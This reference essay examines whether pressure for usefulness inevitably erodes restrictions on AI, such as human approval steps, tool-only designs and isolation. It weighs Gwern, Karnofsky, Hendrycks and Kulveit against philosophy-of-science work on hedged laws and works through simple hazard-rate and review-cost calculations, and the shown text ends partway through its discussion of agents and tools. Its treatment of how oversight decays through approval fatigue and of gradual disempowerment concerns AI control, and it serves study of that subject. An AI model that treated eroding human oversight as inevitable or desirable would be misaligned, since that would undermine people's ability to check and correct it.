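# The argument that usefulness pressure defeats every restriction on AI systems

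## The argument and the terms it uses

Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that no limit which makes an AI system less useful will last, because someone will eventually gain by dropping it. Proposals for keeping AI under control often consist of such limits, such as letting the system advise while people do the acting, or keeping it off the internet. If the view is right, these limits will work only temporarily.

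A programmer uses a coding assistant that asks for approval before it runs a command on her computer. She reads the first few commands, but by the fortieth she approves without looking, and the waiting has started to annoy her. If the program has a setting that turns the prompts off, she will be tempted to use it. If only a rival product has one, she will be tempted to switch. Either way, the approval step may be lost even if nobody wants a less safe assistant.

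### Terms

A *restriction* is a limit on what an AI system may do or reach, or on what people may use it for. A developer, a user or a law can set one. The approval prompt is a developer's restriction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a legal one, the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override the system or disregard its output. The *usefulness cost* of a restriction is what users or developers lose in speed, price, quality or range of tasks because of it. For the prompt, that cost is the waiting and the broken concentration. *Usefulness pressure* is the incentive this cost creates to drop the restriction.

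A *tool AI* only gives information or advice, while people decide and act. An *agent* acts on its own, over several steps, toward a goal that someone gave it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a literature review. With a search engine, the researcher types the queries, opens the papers, follows up their bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and compiling itself. This saves the researcher the work of deciding which papers are relevant, but also takes away their control over that decision. A restriction to tool AI keeps the researcher in control by leaving that work to them, which makes the AI less useful.

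Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, and name four characteristics that raise it, especially in combination:

- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between;
- goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if someone had built it to achieve a measurable objective;
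- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over a long stretch of time.

A tool AI in the strict sense scores near zero on directness of impact. But a developer can raise any of the four properties gradually, so there may be no specific point at which a tool becomes an agent.

*Boxing*, or isolation, means cutting an AI system off from the internet and other ways of affecting the world. A laboratory has boxed a new model if it runs the model on machines with no outside connection and lets a few staff members read its answers on a screen. Boxing and the restriction to tool AI are separate limits, and they are the two standard examples in this debate. A chatbot that only answers questions but can search the web is an unboxed tool, while a program that edits and runs files on a sealed computer is a boxed agent. The essayist Gwern Branwen made the best-known case that tools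 give way to agents, and others have argued that a fully isolated AI would be useless.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The restriction has a usefulness cost.
2. Someone who is able to drop the restriction gains by dropping it.
3. Those who drop it gain users, money or power over those who keep it.
4. No opposing force lasts. A law, an agreement or the fear of an accident may hold the restriction up for a time, but not for good.
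5. So people abandon the restriction.

The first premise limits the argument to restrictions on things people want to do, since a rule against something nobody wants to do hinders no one. The premise about gain does not hold automatically, because the person a restriction hinders is often not the person who can remove it. For example, a user may detest a limit that only the developer can lift, while the developer does better by keeping it because the developer would face any lawsuit.

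If the first three premises are true, they show only that there is pressure against restrictions. The conclusion that every restriction falls also requires the premise that no opposing force lasts. That is a very strong claim, because it covers every kind of opposing force at every future date. Without it, the argument supports only the claim that restrictions tend to fall, which a few surviving restrictions would not refute.

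There are many candidates for a lasting counterforce to usefulness pressure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes an anonymous comment that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Commercial interest can therefore motivate caution as well as haste. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one participant worked on defence surveillance under a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. That law keeps a person in the process however good the machine becomes. A defender of the argument can answer that the law could change, and the study describes only what the law "currently" requires. The problem with this answer is that it could be given about any law still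 in force.

The same study describes the defence case as unusual. Its participants agreed almost unanimously that the present default is a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks or makes decisions as part of the system's operation. Many expected supervision to loosen. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and expected to release them step by step as confidence in the system grew. In that account, people relax the restriction because experience has shown that they need it less. Usefulness pressure may also be at work, and the two causes are hard to tell apart from outside. But a restriction that did its job and then became unnecessary has not been defeated, even though the result resembles the argument's conclusion.

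The conclusion is also ambiguous, because people can abandon a restriction either by removing it or by leaving it in place and no longer taking it seriously. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They connect this to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the more its operator's skills decay, so that the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. In such cases the prompt remains but no longer provides oversight. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) proposes something similar for whole organisations, where competitive pressure may weaken ethical oversight even though the committees and procedures remain. Anyone who counts neglected restrictions as abandoned will find many more cases that support the argument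 than someone who counts only formal removals. Mitchell and colleagues do not regard the decay as inevitable, though. They ask developers to build in deliberate points of friction and deployers to rotate the people who supervise.

### Choice and selection

There are two quite different ways to reach the conclusion, and writers often move between them without notice.

On the choice route, each developer or user weighs the restriction and decides it is too much of a burden, because they notice the burden every day but benefit only when something would otherwise have gone wrong. A company with no rivals could make this choice, and so could the programmer who turns off her prompts. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which human overseers check an AI's outputs carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, companies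 remove the oversight for efficiency.

Removing human review can save considerable money. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that in the final round of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities at an average cost of about $152 per task. The rules forbade human involvement. A salaried reviewer who must approve every step looks expensive by comparison. Ghanem nevertheless argues against full autonomy, which he says the prevailing view assumes is the end point. He would let machines do many tasks unsupervised but keep people in charge of what the software is supposed to do, who answers for it, and whether to halt it.

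His disagreement with the prevailing view points to the weakness of the choice route. People weigh drawbacks differently, and some will look at the same numbers and keep the restriction. All of them would eventually have to change their minds for the argument to hold for every restriction.

In the selection route, those who drop the restriction outcompete those who keep it, even if most would rather keep it. Hendrycks bases his version on three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: variation (individuals differ in their traits), retention (later versions resemble earlier ones), and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others). These conditions are not specific to living things. Applied to a restriction, they require that some firms keep it and others drop it, that next year's products build on this year's, and that the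 products without it win more customers.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose ten firms of equal size sell AI systems, and one of them drops a restriction. Its business then grows by 30% a year, while the other nine grow by 10%. The ratio of its business to theirs starts at 1 to 9 and rises by a factor of 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18, each year. After fourteen years the one firm does more than half of all the business, so most of the AI in use runs without the restriction, even though nine of the ten firms still prefer it.

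In the same calculation, the nine firms' share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, so selection makes the restriction rare but doesn't eliminate it unless falling behind also drives the nine out of business. The result also depends on the growth gap lasting the whole fourteen years. One large fine or public disaster for the unrestricted firm could close or reverse it, so the argument needs the premise that no opposing force lasts as much here as before.

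The two routes also call for different remedies. A law that binds every competitor at once can stop selection among them, because none of them can gain market share by dropping the limit. Each firm is still tempted, however, so evasion remains a problem. Competition may also start again between countries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep human control, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries that did not. By contrast, a firm with strong principles can resist temptation indefinitely, but selection would push it to the margins.

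### How strongly its proponents put it

Few authors write "every", and what they do write is usually weaker than the argument as its critics and admirers repeat it.

Chan and colleagues expect that "current limitations and barriers will be surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy". This is narrower than the full claim, because the limitations they have just listed are mostly technical weaknesses, such as poor planning and a habit of making things up, which nobody imposed on purpose. Their reasons for expecting deployment anyway do apply to deliberate limits, though. A system that needs less human intervention does the work more cheaply and can find solutions that no person would have specified. A military that adopts one may force its rivals to follow. Their forecast about deployment has held up. By 2026, Mitchell and colleagues could report that agents were in use at scale and that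 agents still invented tools that do not exist. That is decent evidence that developers will ship a flawed product, but it is little help in predicting whether they will remove a safeguard. Chan and colleagues also reject the charge that they treat the outcome as fixed, and note that one can campaign for bans on particular uses while working to reduce the harm of whatever gets built.

The closest claim to "every restriction" comes from legal scholarship on companies that AI might run. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), corporate boards remain essential only while people are at least competitive at some tasks, including monitoring. As machines overtake people, the need for directors' oversight erodes, which "from this perspective" is "just a matter of time". This perspective judges oversight only by who performs it better. If someone wants human directors because a person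 ought to answer for what a company does, better machine performance doesn't remove that reason.

Hendrycks writes only that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development and that evolutionary pressure "may try to subvert" any internal constraint. He is more definite that selection will operate, because he thinks AI systems will plainly meet Lewontin's conditions, but he leaves open how intense it will be. As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he cites the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later deep learning systems perform better and are much harder to understand. Researchers did give up a safety property for performance, but inspectability was a by-product of the older method and no one had imposed it as a limit, so this is at most indirect evidence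 about restrictions. Hendrycks also doesn't think the outcome is certain. He recommends regulation modeled on aviation's, and urges companies and states to cooperate so closely that the competitive pressure disappears.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the selection route to human oversight in firms and governments. They make the strongest claim of all in their summary, where they write that decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They are more tentative in the body of the paper, where they write that companies that maintain strict human oversight "would likely" be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially" to the point of becoming uncompetitive. They add that the more value a limit on AI influence sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it, and they expect such limits to serve mostly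 as stopgaps.

They also argue for the premise that no opposing force lasts, which the others mostly leave unargued. They reason that the forces which might protect a restriction are themselves open to influence. A company that profits from replacing people with AI can spend part of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, weakening the laws and attitudes that stood in its way. The tobacco industry did this for decades. The mechanism is real and explains how a counterforce could give way, but it does not establish that every counterforce must. They describe the links between economy, state and culture as neutral toward human values, which means influence can also run from voters and legislators to firms. They believe that people can still intervene.

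## How the claim could be tested

If a firm kept strict human oversight for thirty years and stayed profitable, that would count against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect such firms to be displaced, but not against Hendrycks, who hedges his claim with "may be". What counts as evidence depends on the claim being tested, and is easier to settle before looking at cases.

### Three readings

On the strict reading, people eventually abandon every restriction that makes AI systems less useful, so one such restriction that lasted for good would refute it. On the weaker tendency reading, a loss of usefulness always creates pressure to drop a restriction, but other forces may keep people from dropping it, so a surviving restriction would not refute this reading. On the statistical reading, restrictions that reduce usefulness more are, on average, dropped sooner. That would be wrong if restrictions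 that greatly reduce usefulness lasted about as long as those that reduce it only slightly.

Writers can switch from one reading of the claim to another between adjacent sentences. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern lists several possible obstacles to the move from tools to agents, including legal regulation, fear of very bad outcomes, and worry that many systems could fail at once, as when someone hacks a whole fleet of drones. These "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", Gwern concedes, "but the pressure will always be there". The last clause describes only a tendency, so it could still be true if every country banned agents tomorrow and the bans held for a century.

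In the next sentence, Gwern makes a firmer prediction, that people will "systematically" prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse. This would be false if, for instance, agents matched tools on quality and price and buyers in many industries still chose tools. Later in the essay, Gwern gives a third version, that some people "will inevitably choose to use agents" because preferences differ. A handful of users would make this true, even if nearly everyone else kept the restriction.

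Other authors' wording varies in the same way. The LessWrong post *AGI isn't just a technology* cites Gwern with approval under the heading "Agency seems inevitable" and says it is implausible that humanity will collectively stop short of fully agentic AI. One developer anywhere could make that prediction true while all the others held back, even though it sounds like the strict reading. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a tendency in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that as developers train AIs to be more effective, the AIs "will tend to behave more like agents". This is easier to test than Gwern's concession, because researchers can compare systems with more and less of that training.

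### Tendencies and trends

The classic defence of tendency statements comes from John Stuart Mill. In *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844), he argued that people who go wrong in generalizing about society usually do so by predicting a result when they should predict only "a tendency to that result", by which he meant a power that acts with a certain intensity in that direction. In his example, a balloon is an exception to the law that all heavy bodies fall, but not to the law that all heavy bodies tend to fall, because gravity still pulls on the balloon while the air holds it up.

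Gwern's concession is respectable by this standard, but Mill expected more of a tendency than having no exceptions. He pointed out that the air that holds up a balloon also slows every other falling body. Similarly, an opposing force strong enough to save some restrictions should delay the fall of others. Usefulness pressure should also have visible effects where a restriction survives. Users should be looking for workarounds, firms should be lobbying for exemptions, and rivals should be advertising products without the limit. If a restriction made a system much less useful and nobody was trying to escape it, that would count against even the claim that usefulness pressure is a tendency.

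A tendency in Mill's sense also has a strength. Mill compared opposing causes to friction, which people at first allowed for by guesswork and later learned to estimate accurately. Gwern does not estimate the strength of the pressure, or of the law and fear that oppose it, so a reader cannot work out which will be stronger in a given case.

Mill thought that economics had to reason from simplified assumptions, such as that people always seek the most wealth for the least labour. The usefulness argument rests on a similar assumption about developers. Mill defended this method because society rarely permits a decisive experiment. Testing how trade restrictions affect national wealth, for example, would require two nations alike in every other respect. But he also wanted economists to compare their predictions with actual cases whenever they could, because a mismatch may reveal a cause they overlooked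 or show that their premises cover only a small part of what decides the outcome. He wrote that those who do not check should have no opinion on practical questions or hold it "with extreme modesty".

The long dispute over Karl Marx's law of the falling rate of profit shows what can happen to a claim about a tendency. In the third volume of *Capital* (1894), Marx defined the rate of profit as s/(c + v), where c is what the owner spends on machinery and materials, v is what he spends on wages, and s is the surplus he keeps from what the workers produce. Competition drives firms to mechanize, so c grows relative to v. If s/v stays the same, the rate of profit must fall. For example, if s/v is 1, raising c/v from 1 to 4 lowers the rate from 50% to 20%.

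Marx then listed counteracting causes, including more intense work, lower wages, cheaper machinery and foreign trade. If these raise s/v to 2.5 while c/v rises to 4, the rate of profit stays at 50%. Marx therefore held that the law operates only as a tendency. This made it very hard to refute, because a defender can cite the law when profits fall and the counteracting causes when they hold steady. Marx did name those causes in advance, but he did not establish how strong they would be or for how long. Economists who want to test the law have to measure the two ratios separately instead of arguing from the profit rate alone. Anyone testing the claim about AI restrictions likewise needs to measure the pressure, and whatever opposes it, independently of whether the restriction fell.

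Karl Popper would have objected to the word "always". He separates laws from trends in passages of *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints. To explain why a thread broke, he says, we need a law (threads of this kind break under more than one pound) and an initial condition (someone hung two pounds on it). A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Marx saw a trend toward the accumulation of means of production, but Popper would hardly expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He accused historicists, who believe in laws of historical development, of forgetting such conditions. His remedy was to keep trying to imagine circumstances in which the trend would disappear.

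Usefulness pressure could weaken or even reverse under several conditions. Checking software might become so fast that users no longer notice it, making a restricted product almost as useful as an unrestricted one. Insurers might charge so much to cover an unrestricted product that the restricted one works out cheaper. Some customers, such as hospitals, may want the restriction and pay extra for it. Calling the pressure permanent is therefore a prediction that such conditions won't arise.

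Popper also thought that nobody can test a universal law on a single historical process. He wrote that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly. This is a serious problem for claims about how human control of AI as a whole will turn out, since that will happen only once. It is less serious for claims about individual restrictions, since many firms and countries have set them. But a few companies set most of the important ones within a few years of each other, so they are far from independent trials.

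Herbert Marcuse, reviewing Popper's book in *Historical Laws* (1959), complained that he often could not tell who had held the theory it attacked. Critics of the usefulness argument risk the same objection if they refute only its strict reading, because most of the argument's proponents do not hold that reading.

### Exceptions and excuses

Philosophers of science discuss this difficulty under the name *ceteris paribus* laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes it as a dilemma between falsity and triviality. If the claim is that all restrictions that reduce usefulness are dropped, a single one that lasts makes it false. If we add "unless something interferes", the claim may become trivial, because any restriction that lasts could be put down to interference.

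Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, argue that adding the clause "other things being equal" to a claim makes it untestable. If all Fs are Gs, other things being equal, we cannot infer that a particular F is a G, or even that it probably is, because we have no estimate of how often other things fail to be equal. If we can state the interfering factors in a form that someone could check, we should replace the clause with them, but if we can't, we have no way to properly test the claim.

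A metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature, unless someone is hammering on one end, or has encased it in something rigid, and so on. Physicists can replace this seemingly endless list of exceptions with the single condition that no external stress acts on the bar's boundary. Nobody has found a comparable condition for AI restrictions. A list such as "law, fear and other circumstances" still only gives examples of exceptions, as the hammering and the casing do for the bar.

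Earman and colleagues do think that people who make such statements often have a point. If an oncologist says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, we can ask for her reasons. She might answer that smokers are more likely than non-smokers to have lung cancer, and that compounds in tobacco smoke turn normal cells cancerous at a higher rate in the laboratory. The hedged sentence loosely summarizes these precise claims, which researchers can test. Someone who believes in usefulness pressure should answer the same question with the statistical reading, or something close to it.

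According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguished hedged laws that hold only when disturbing factors are absent from comparative ones, which compare two situations that are otherwise alike. One comparative law is that more alcohol in a driver's blood raises the probability of an accident. Researchers can test comparative laws by experiment without knowing what the other factors are, because random assignment spreads those factors evenly over the two groups. A software company could do this with approval prompts by showing frequent prompts to a random half of its users and rare prompts to the other half, then counting how many in each half switch them off. Nobody can randomize national laws or a company's public promises, so the evidence about those has to come from history.

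Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey defend hedged laws in a 1995 paper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes their view, anyone who asserts such a law promises to explain each exception by a factor independent of the law, and there must be evidence for that factor besides the exception itself. The law must also explain something in its own right. If a restriction survives and someone attributes this to fear of lawsuits, Pietroski and Rey would want evidence of that fear elsewhere, perhaps in the firm's insurance costs or its handling of other products.

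This requirement is sensible but too weak. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, tried it on the "law" that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. Each sphere that does not conduct has a molecular structure that explains why, and chemists can confirm that structure independently, so the absurd law passes. Schurz showed that the account requires little more than that every event have some identifiable cause. A diligent historian will likewise always find a history that explains why a restriction survived, but that does not show that other restrictions fell because they made AI systems less useful.

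Lange (2002) takes a more generous view of open-ended clauses. His example is the claim that only aristocrats became officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, committed fraud, had shown unusual gallantry, "or something like that". The list is unfinished, but we have a fair idea of what would belong on it and what would be a real counterexample. Lange contrasts this with someone who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile but adds a new exception after each failure, such as for this track or for a sunny Tuesday in March. We soon realize that the runner has not committed to anything.

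He also allows scientists to leave out factors that are too rare to matter. Economists need not mention comets when they state the law of supply, even though a comet strike would upset it. But AI companies deal with laws, liability and public anger all the time, so someone who predicts that restrictions will fall "unless something unusual happens" can't fairly count these as unusual.

Glymour replies to Earman and colleagues in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, arguing that inquirers can verify or refute at least some hedged claims "in the limit". Roughly, someone who kept collecting evidence forever would eventually settle on the right answer, without necessarily knowing when they had reached it. That may be enough for such claims to count as scientific, but it is not much help to a government that has to decide whether to rely on a restriction for the next ten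 years.

### Four ways to protect the claim from evidence

People seldom set out to make a claim irrefutable, but there are four habits that have this effect on the claim about usefulness pressure.

The easiest mistake to make in testing the claim is to set no deadline. If restrictions fall "sooner or later", every restriction now in force can be counted as one that hasn't fallen yet. Even a rough date makes the claim possible to check, as in "Most limits of this kind will be gone within five years".

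A test also has to use evidence from before the outcome to estimate how much each restriction reduced usefulness. Such evidence includes delays, prices, tasks the system would not do, complaints, and what competitors offered at the time. If restrictions are instead judged burdensome because they were dropped, and light because they lasted, burden and removal will correlate perfectly whether or not the claim is true.

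A defender of the argument may count any weakening of a restriction as abandonment, but almost every rule that lasts will acquire an exception or be broken by someone. By that standard, countries have abandoned their speed limits, since many drivers exceed them. Critics can make the opposite mistake and count a rule as still in force when everyone ignores it. Approval prompts that users have stopped reading fall somewhere between abandoned and in force.

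Finally, a defender can credit every survival to an outside force, for example by saying that a restriction would have fallen without the law that supported it. This may well be true, but the strict reading depends on the premise that no opposing force lasts, so a law that has held for decades is evidence against that premise and can't be set aside as interference. Pietroski and Rey's requirement and Lange's example of the runner both apply here. The defender should have named the force beforehand, and there should be evidence for it apart from the survival it is supposed to explain.

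### Why "eventually" tells us so little

A small calculation makes the problem with deadlines clearer. It is this reference's own illustration and the numbers are invented. Suppose that restrictions of a certain kind fall at a constant hazard rate h, the chance per year that one still in place will be dropped. The share that survives for t years is then

exp(−ht).

At h = 0.02, 37% of the restrictions survive for 50 years, and half are gone after about 35 years. At h = 0.5, only 8% survive for 5 years, and half are gone after about 17 months. A restriction's chance of falling within any one year at h = 0.5 is about 39% rather than 50%, because the formula applies the rate continuously to a shrinking group.

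Any restriction with a constant hazard rate h above zero will eventually fall, because its probability of surviving to time t, exp(−ht), approaches zero. But the size of h matters to anyone who wants to use a restriction. One with a hazard rate of 0.02 could protect people through several generations of technology, while it would be foolish to plan around one with a rate of 0.5. The informative claim is that h is higher for restrictions that reduce usefulness more. Statisticians often write this kind of relationship as h = h₀·exp(bx), where x would be the reduction in usefulness and h₀ the hazard rate of a restriction that causes no reduction. If b is above zero, restrictions that reduce usefulness more fall sooner. If b is zero, the reduction makes no difference to how long they last, even though they all still fall eventually.

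The calculation also bears on Gwern's concession, because some restrictions can survive a pressure that never goes away. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.5 and shrinks as 0.5·exp(−0.5t), perhaps because people get used to the restriction and build their work around it. The rate never reaches zero, but its total over all future years is only 1, so exp(−1), or 37%, of the restrictions survive forever. Every restriction falls only if the pressure stays strong enough for long enough, which the premise that no opposing force lasts is supposed to guarantee.

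### The scoring rule

Each case gets one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What has to have happened |
|---|---|
| Dropped | Whoever set the limit removed it, and no other limit against the same danger took its place. |
| Weakened | The limit remains, but it covers fewer uses or users than before, or someone has documented that people no longer apply it. |
| Replaced | Whoever set the limit removed it and put a different limit against the same danger in its place. |
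| Kept | The limit still covers everything it covered at the start. |
| Brought back | Someone dropped or weakened the limit and later restored it, fully or in part. |

Alongside the outcome, each record needs the limit's dates, cost and scope. The dates are when the limit began and when it changed or, if it hasn't changed, the latest date for which there is evidence that it still held. The evidence for the cost has to be older than the outcome, for the reason given above. The scope is whom the limit bound and for which uses. Without it, one company's decision about one product can be mistaken for the behaviour of a whole industry.

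A hypothetical coding assistant goes on sale in January and asks for approval before every command. Users complain all spring about the waiting, and in June the company lets paying customers turn the prompts off. This case would be recorded as a restriction that put a heavy burden on users and was "weakened" after five months for one product's paying customers. A rival product that still has its prompts would be a separate case, recorded as "kept".

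Recording a restriction as "dropped" does not explain why it was dropped. The company may have removed it because nobody needed it any more, so the case supports the claim only if there is separate evidence that usefulness pressure was at work. Accepting a guess here would be unfair if independent evidence is required when a restriction survives.

Replacement is the hardest outcome to interpret. If the new limit hinders users less than the old one and protects as well, the result is much better than the argument predicts. If it protects less, the case is closer to a weakening. If people remove a limit and later restore it, the case is evidence both for and against the argument, because the pressure was enough to remove the limit but not to keep it from returning.

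### Which cases come to notice

A collection of well-known cases will overrepresent restrictions that were dropped, even if the person who compiled it had no wish to prove a point. Reporters write about it when a company drops a safety limit, and critics save the articles, but there is usually nothing to report when a limit stays in force for another year.

This can distort an estimate badly. The hazard rate is the number of restrictions that fell divided by the total years that all restrictions were in force, including those still standing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six of ten restrictions fell after two years each and the other four are still standing after seven. The rate is then six falls in 40 years, or 0.15 per year. A researcher who had heard only of the six would count six falls in 12 years and get 0.5 per year, more than three times too high.

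Developers also choose which restrictions to adopt. They will rarely impose a limit that would make a product worthless, so the record contains few of the restrictions that reduce usefulness most, and we can't use it to estimate how long those would have lasted. Many restrictions on AI are also only a few years old. At a hazard rate of 0.02 per year, about 90% of them would still be in place after five years, so a recent limit's survival is weak evidence that it will last.

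The opposite bias arises when someone goes looking for survivors. A critic might pick the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land, for example, because it lasted for decades. A survivor picked this way is stronger evidence the less likely it was to survive. Out of a hundred restrictions with a hazard rate of 0.5, about eight would reach their fifth year by luck alone, and a critic could present any of them as a counterexample. The chance that even one of the hundred would reach its fiftieth year is less than one in 700 million. A restriction that blocked something useful for that long can't plausibly have had a hazard rate anywhere near 0.5 throughout, however it was found.

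## Tool AIs and the push toward agents

The best-known proposal to keep AI in an advisory role comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was co-running the charity evaluator GiveWell when he made it. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that expected advanced AI to pursue goals of its own and hoped to make those goals harmless. Karnofsky did not see why such an AI would need goals. He raised this with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, in emails that appear with *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). On 15 May 2011 he suggested that a very capable AI could work like Google Maps. You name a destination, it shows you a route, and you ask for another if you dislike the first. It doesn't drive your car unless you connect it to the car, and Karnofsky called making that connection "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable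 person".

Holden Karnofsky made the case for tool AI publicly in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Wherever programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can replace the acting step with a display step. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its top answers with a score for each.

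Karnofsky believed that nearly all software already worked as a tool or could easily be set up to. He therefore expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to be a tool by default, and thought developers would not have to give anything up. But he overstated how passive software is, since spam filters move mail and anti-lock brakes release the wheels without a person's approval. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so reasonable people were tempted to connect a route planner to a car, although making it work took many years.

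Some of the people Karnofsky talked to had objected that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone greedy enough to do that would also ignore the institute's safety research, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair point against the institute, but developers would still have the same reason to race. It also means that building tools instead of agents is no longer the default and becomes a restriction that someone has to enforce.

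Tallinn had raised a more ordinary kind of competition in an email of 25 May 2011. If several groups ran rival advisory AIs, he wrote, each would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to cut the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed the next day but didn't think the point was very relevant, because he expected the first unscrupulous group with such a system to win outright. Several companies have since sold systems of similar ability at the same time, which is much closer to the situation Tallinn described.

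### The reviewer as bottleneck

The economic half of Gwern's essay makes Tallinn's point in more detail, using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As engineers speed up one step of a process, the other steps take up a larger share of the total time, so speeding up that step further achieves less. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, improving the rest can make the system at most twice as fast.

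Suppose a machine takes 60 minutes to do a job and a person takes another 10 to review it. Skipping the review cuts the total from 70 minutes to 60, which makes the job about 1.17 times as fast. Few people would give up a safeguard for that. Now suppose the machine becomes ten times as fast while the reviewer's speed stays the same.

| Machine time | Time with review | Gain in speed from dropping review |
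|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 1.17 times |
| 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 2.7 times |
| 0.6 minutes | 10.6 minutes | 17.7 times |

The gain from dropping the review is 1 + r/m, where r is the review time and m is the machine time. As m shrinks, the gain grows without limit, so the pressure to drop the review increases as the machine gets faster. A review step that people have tolerated for years may therefore become intolerable even if the review itself hasn't changed.

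How much human review reduces an AI system's usefulness depends on whether anyone is waiting for each result. If jobs come in a queue, the system can start the next one while the reviewer reads the last. If the reviewer can read six jobs an hour, a system that needs an hour per job finishes one an hour with or without review. A system that needs six minutes per job could finish ten an hour, so removing the reviewer would raise output by two thirds, but so would hiring a second one. Many firms will pay that extra salary if the review is worth it. In high-frequency trading, extra reviewers don't help because the price moves before anyone can read the order.

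Gwern's best example of a human becoming useless is "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, and the human chose among the moves they suggested. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including misclicks, and people now mostly prepare openings in advance. Gwern adds that human error also causes most airliner accidents, and doubts that a pilot makes flights safer on balance. Airlines still fly with pilots, however. Nobody dies when a chess program misjudges a position, so players could safely find out when they had stopped being useful.

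### Adding the cost of failures

The table doesn't count the time that review saves by catching errors. Suppose one in 200 of the six-minute machine's unreviewed jobs goes wrong and takes 100 hours to fix, which adds an average of 30 minutes per job. If the reviewer catches nine failures out of ten, the average loss falls to 3 minutes. A job then takes an average of 16 + 3 = 19 minutes with review, compared with 6 + 30 = 36 minutes without it.

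A faster machine would not justify dropping the review, because doing so can never save more than the 10 minutes the review takes. Even if the machine worked instantly, a reviewed job would take 13 minutes on average and an unreviewed one 30. A more reliable machine could justify it. If only one job in 1,000 goes wrong, an unreviewed job takes 12 minutes on average and a reviewed one 16.6, so the firm should drop the review. With these numbers, review saves time only if more than one job in 540 goes wrong.

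Greater speed and greater reliability both count as capability, but they affect the argument differently. If a firm drops the review because failures have become rare, the restriction has served its purpose, and the firm is doing what Karnofsky recommended for data collection, where he would let programmers remove steps of human review once the system clearly worked as intended. If a firm drops the review because rivals are faster, while failures are still common, usefulness pressure has defeated a restriction that was worth keeping.

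That can easily happen when someone else bears the loss from failures. Suppose the firm bears only a tenth of the loss in the original example and its customers bear the rest. An unreviewed job then takes the firm 9 minutes and a reviewed one 16.3, so it drops the review even though the firm and its customers combined are worse off. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest where firms have little liability for failures.

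Gwern predicts that people will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern writes that a human may be worth replacing with an AI that is inferior in many respects but better in a key one such as cost or speed. So the prediction is that buyers will accept somewhat worse agents, but not much worse ones. Without some measure of "considerably", almost any pattern of sales would fit this prediction. A fair test would first compare the total cost of the agent and the tool, including the cost of failures.

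The essay's example of a failure is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes in August 2012, when faulty software flooded the market with orders. Gwern isn't surprised, since a firm in that business can't stay profitable with many humans in the process. The loss nearly destroyed Knight, but trading stayed automated. That fits the prediction, at least in an industry where slow systems earn nothing.

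### The superset proof

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can decline to do anything except answer questions, in which case it behaves as a tool. It therefore has all of the tool's options and some more. If T is the set of ways a tool can behave, A the larger set of ways an agent can behave, and V the value of the result, then

max V over A ≥ max V over T.

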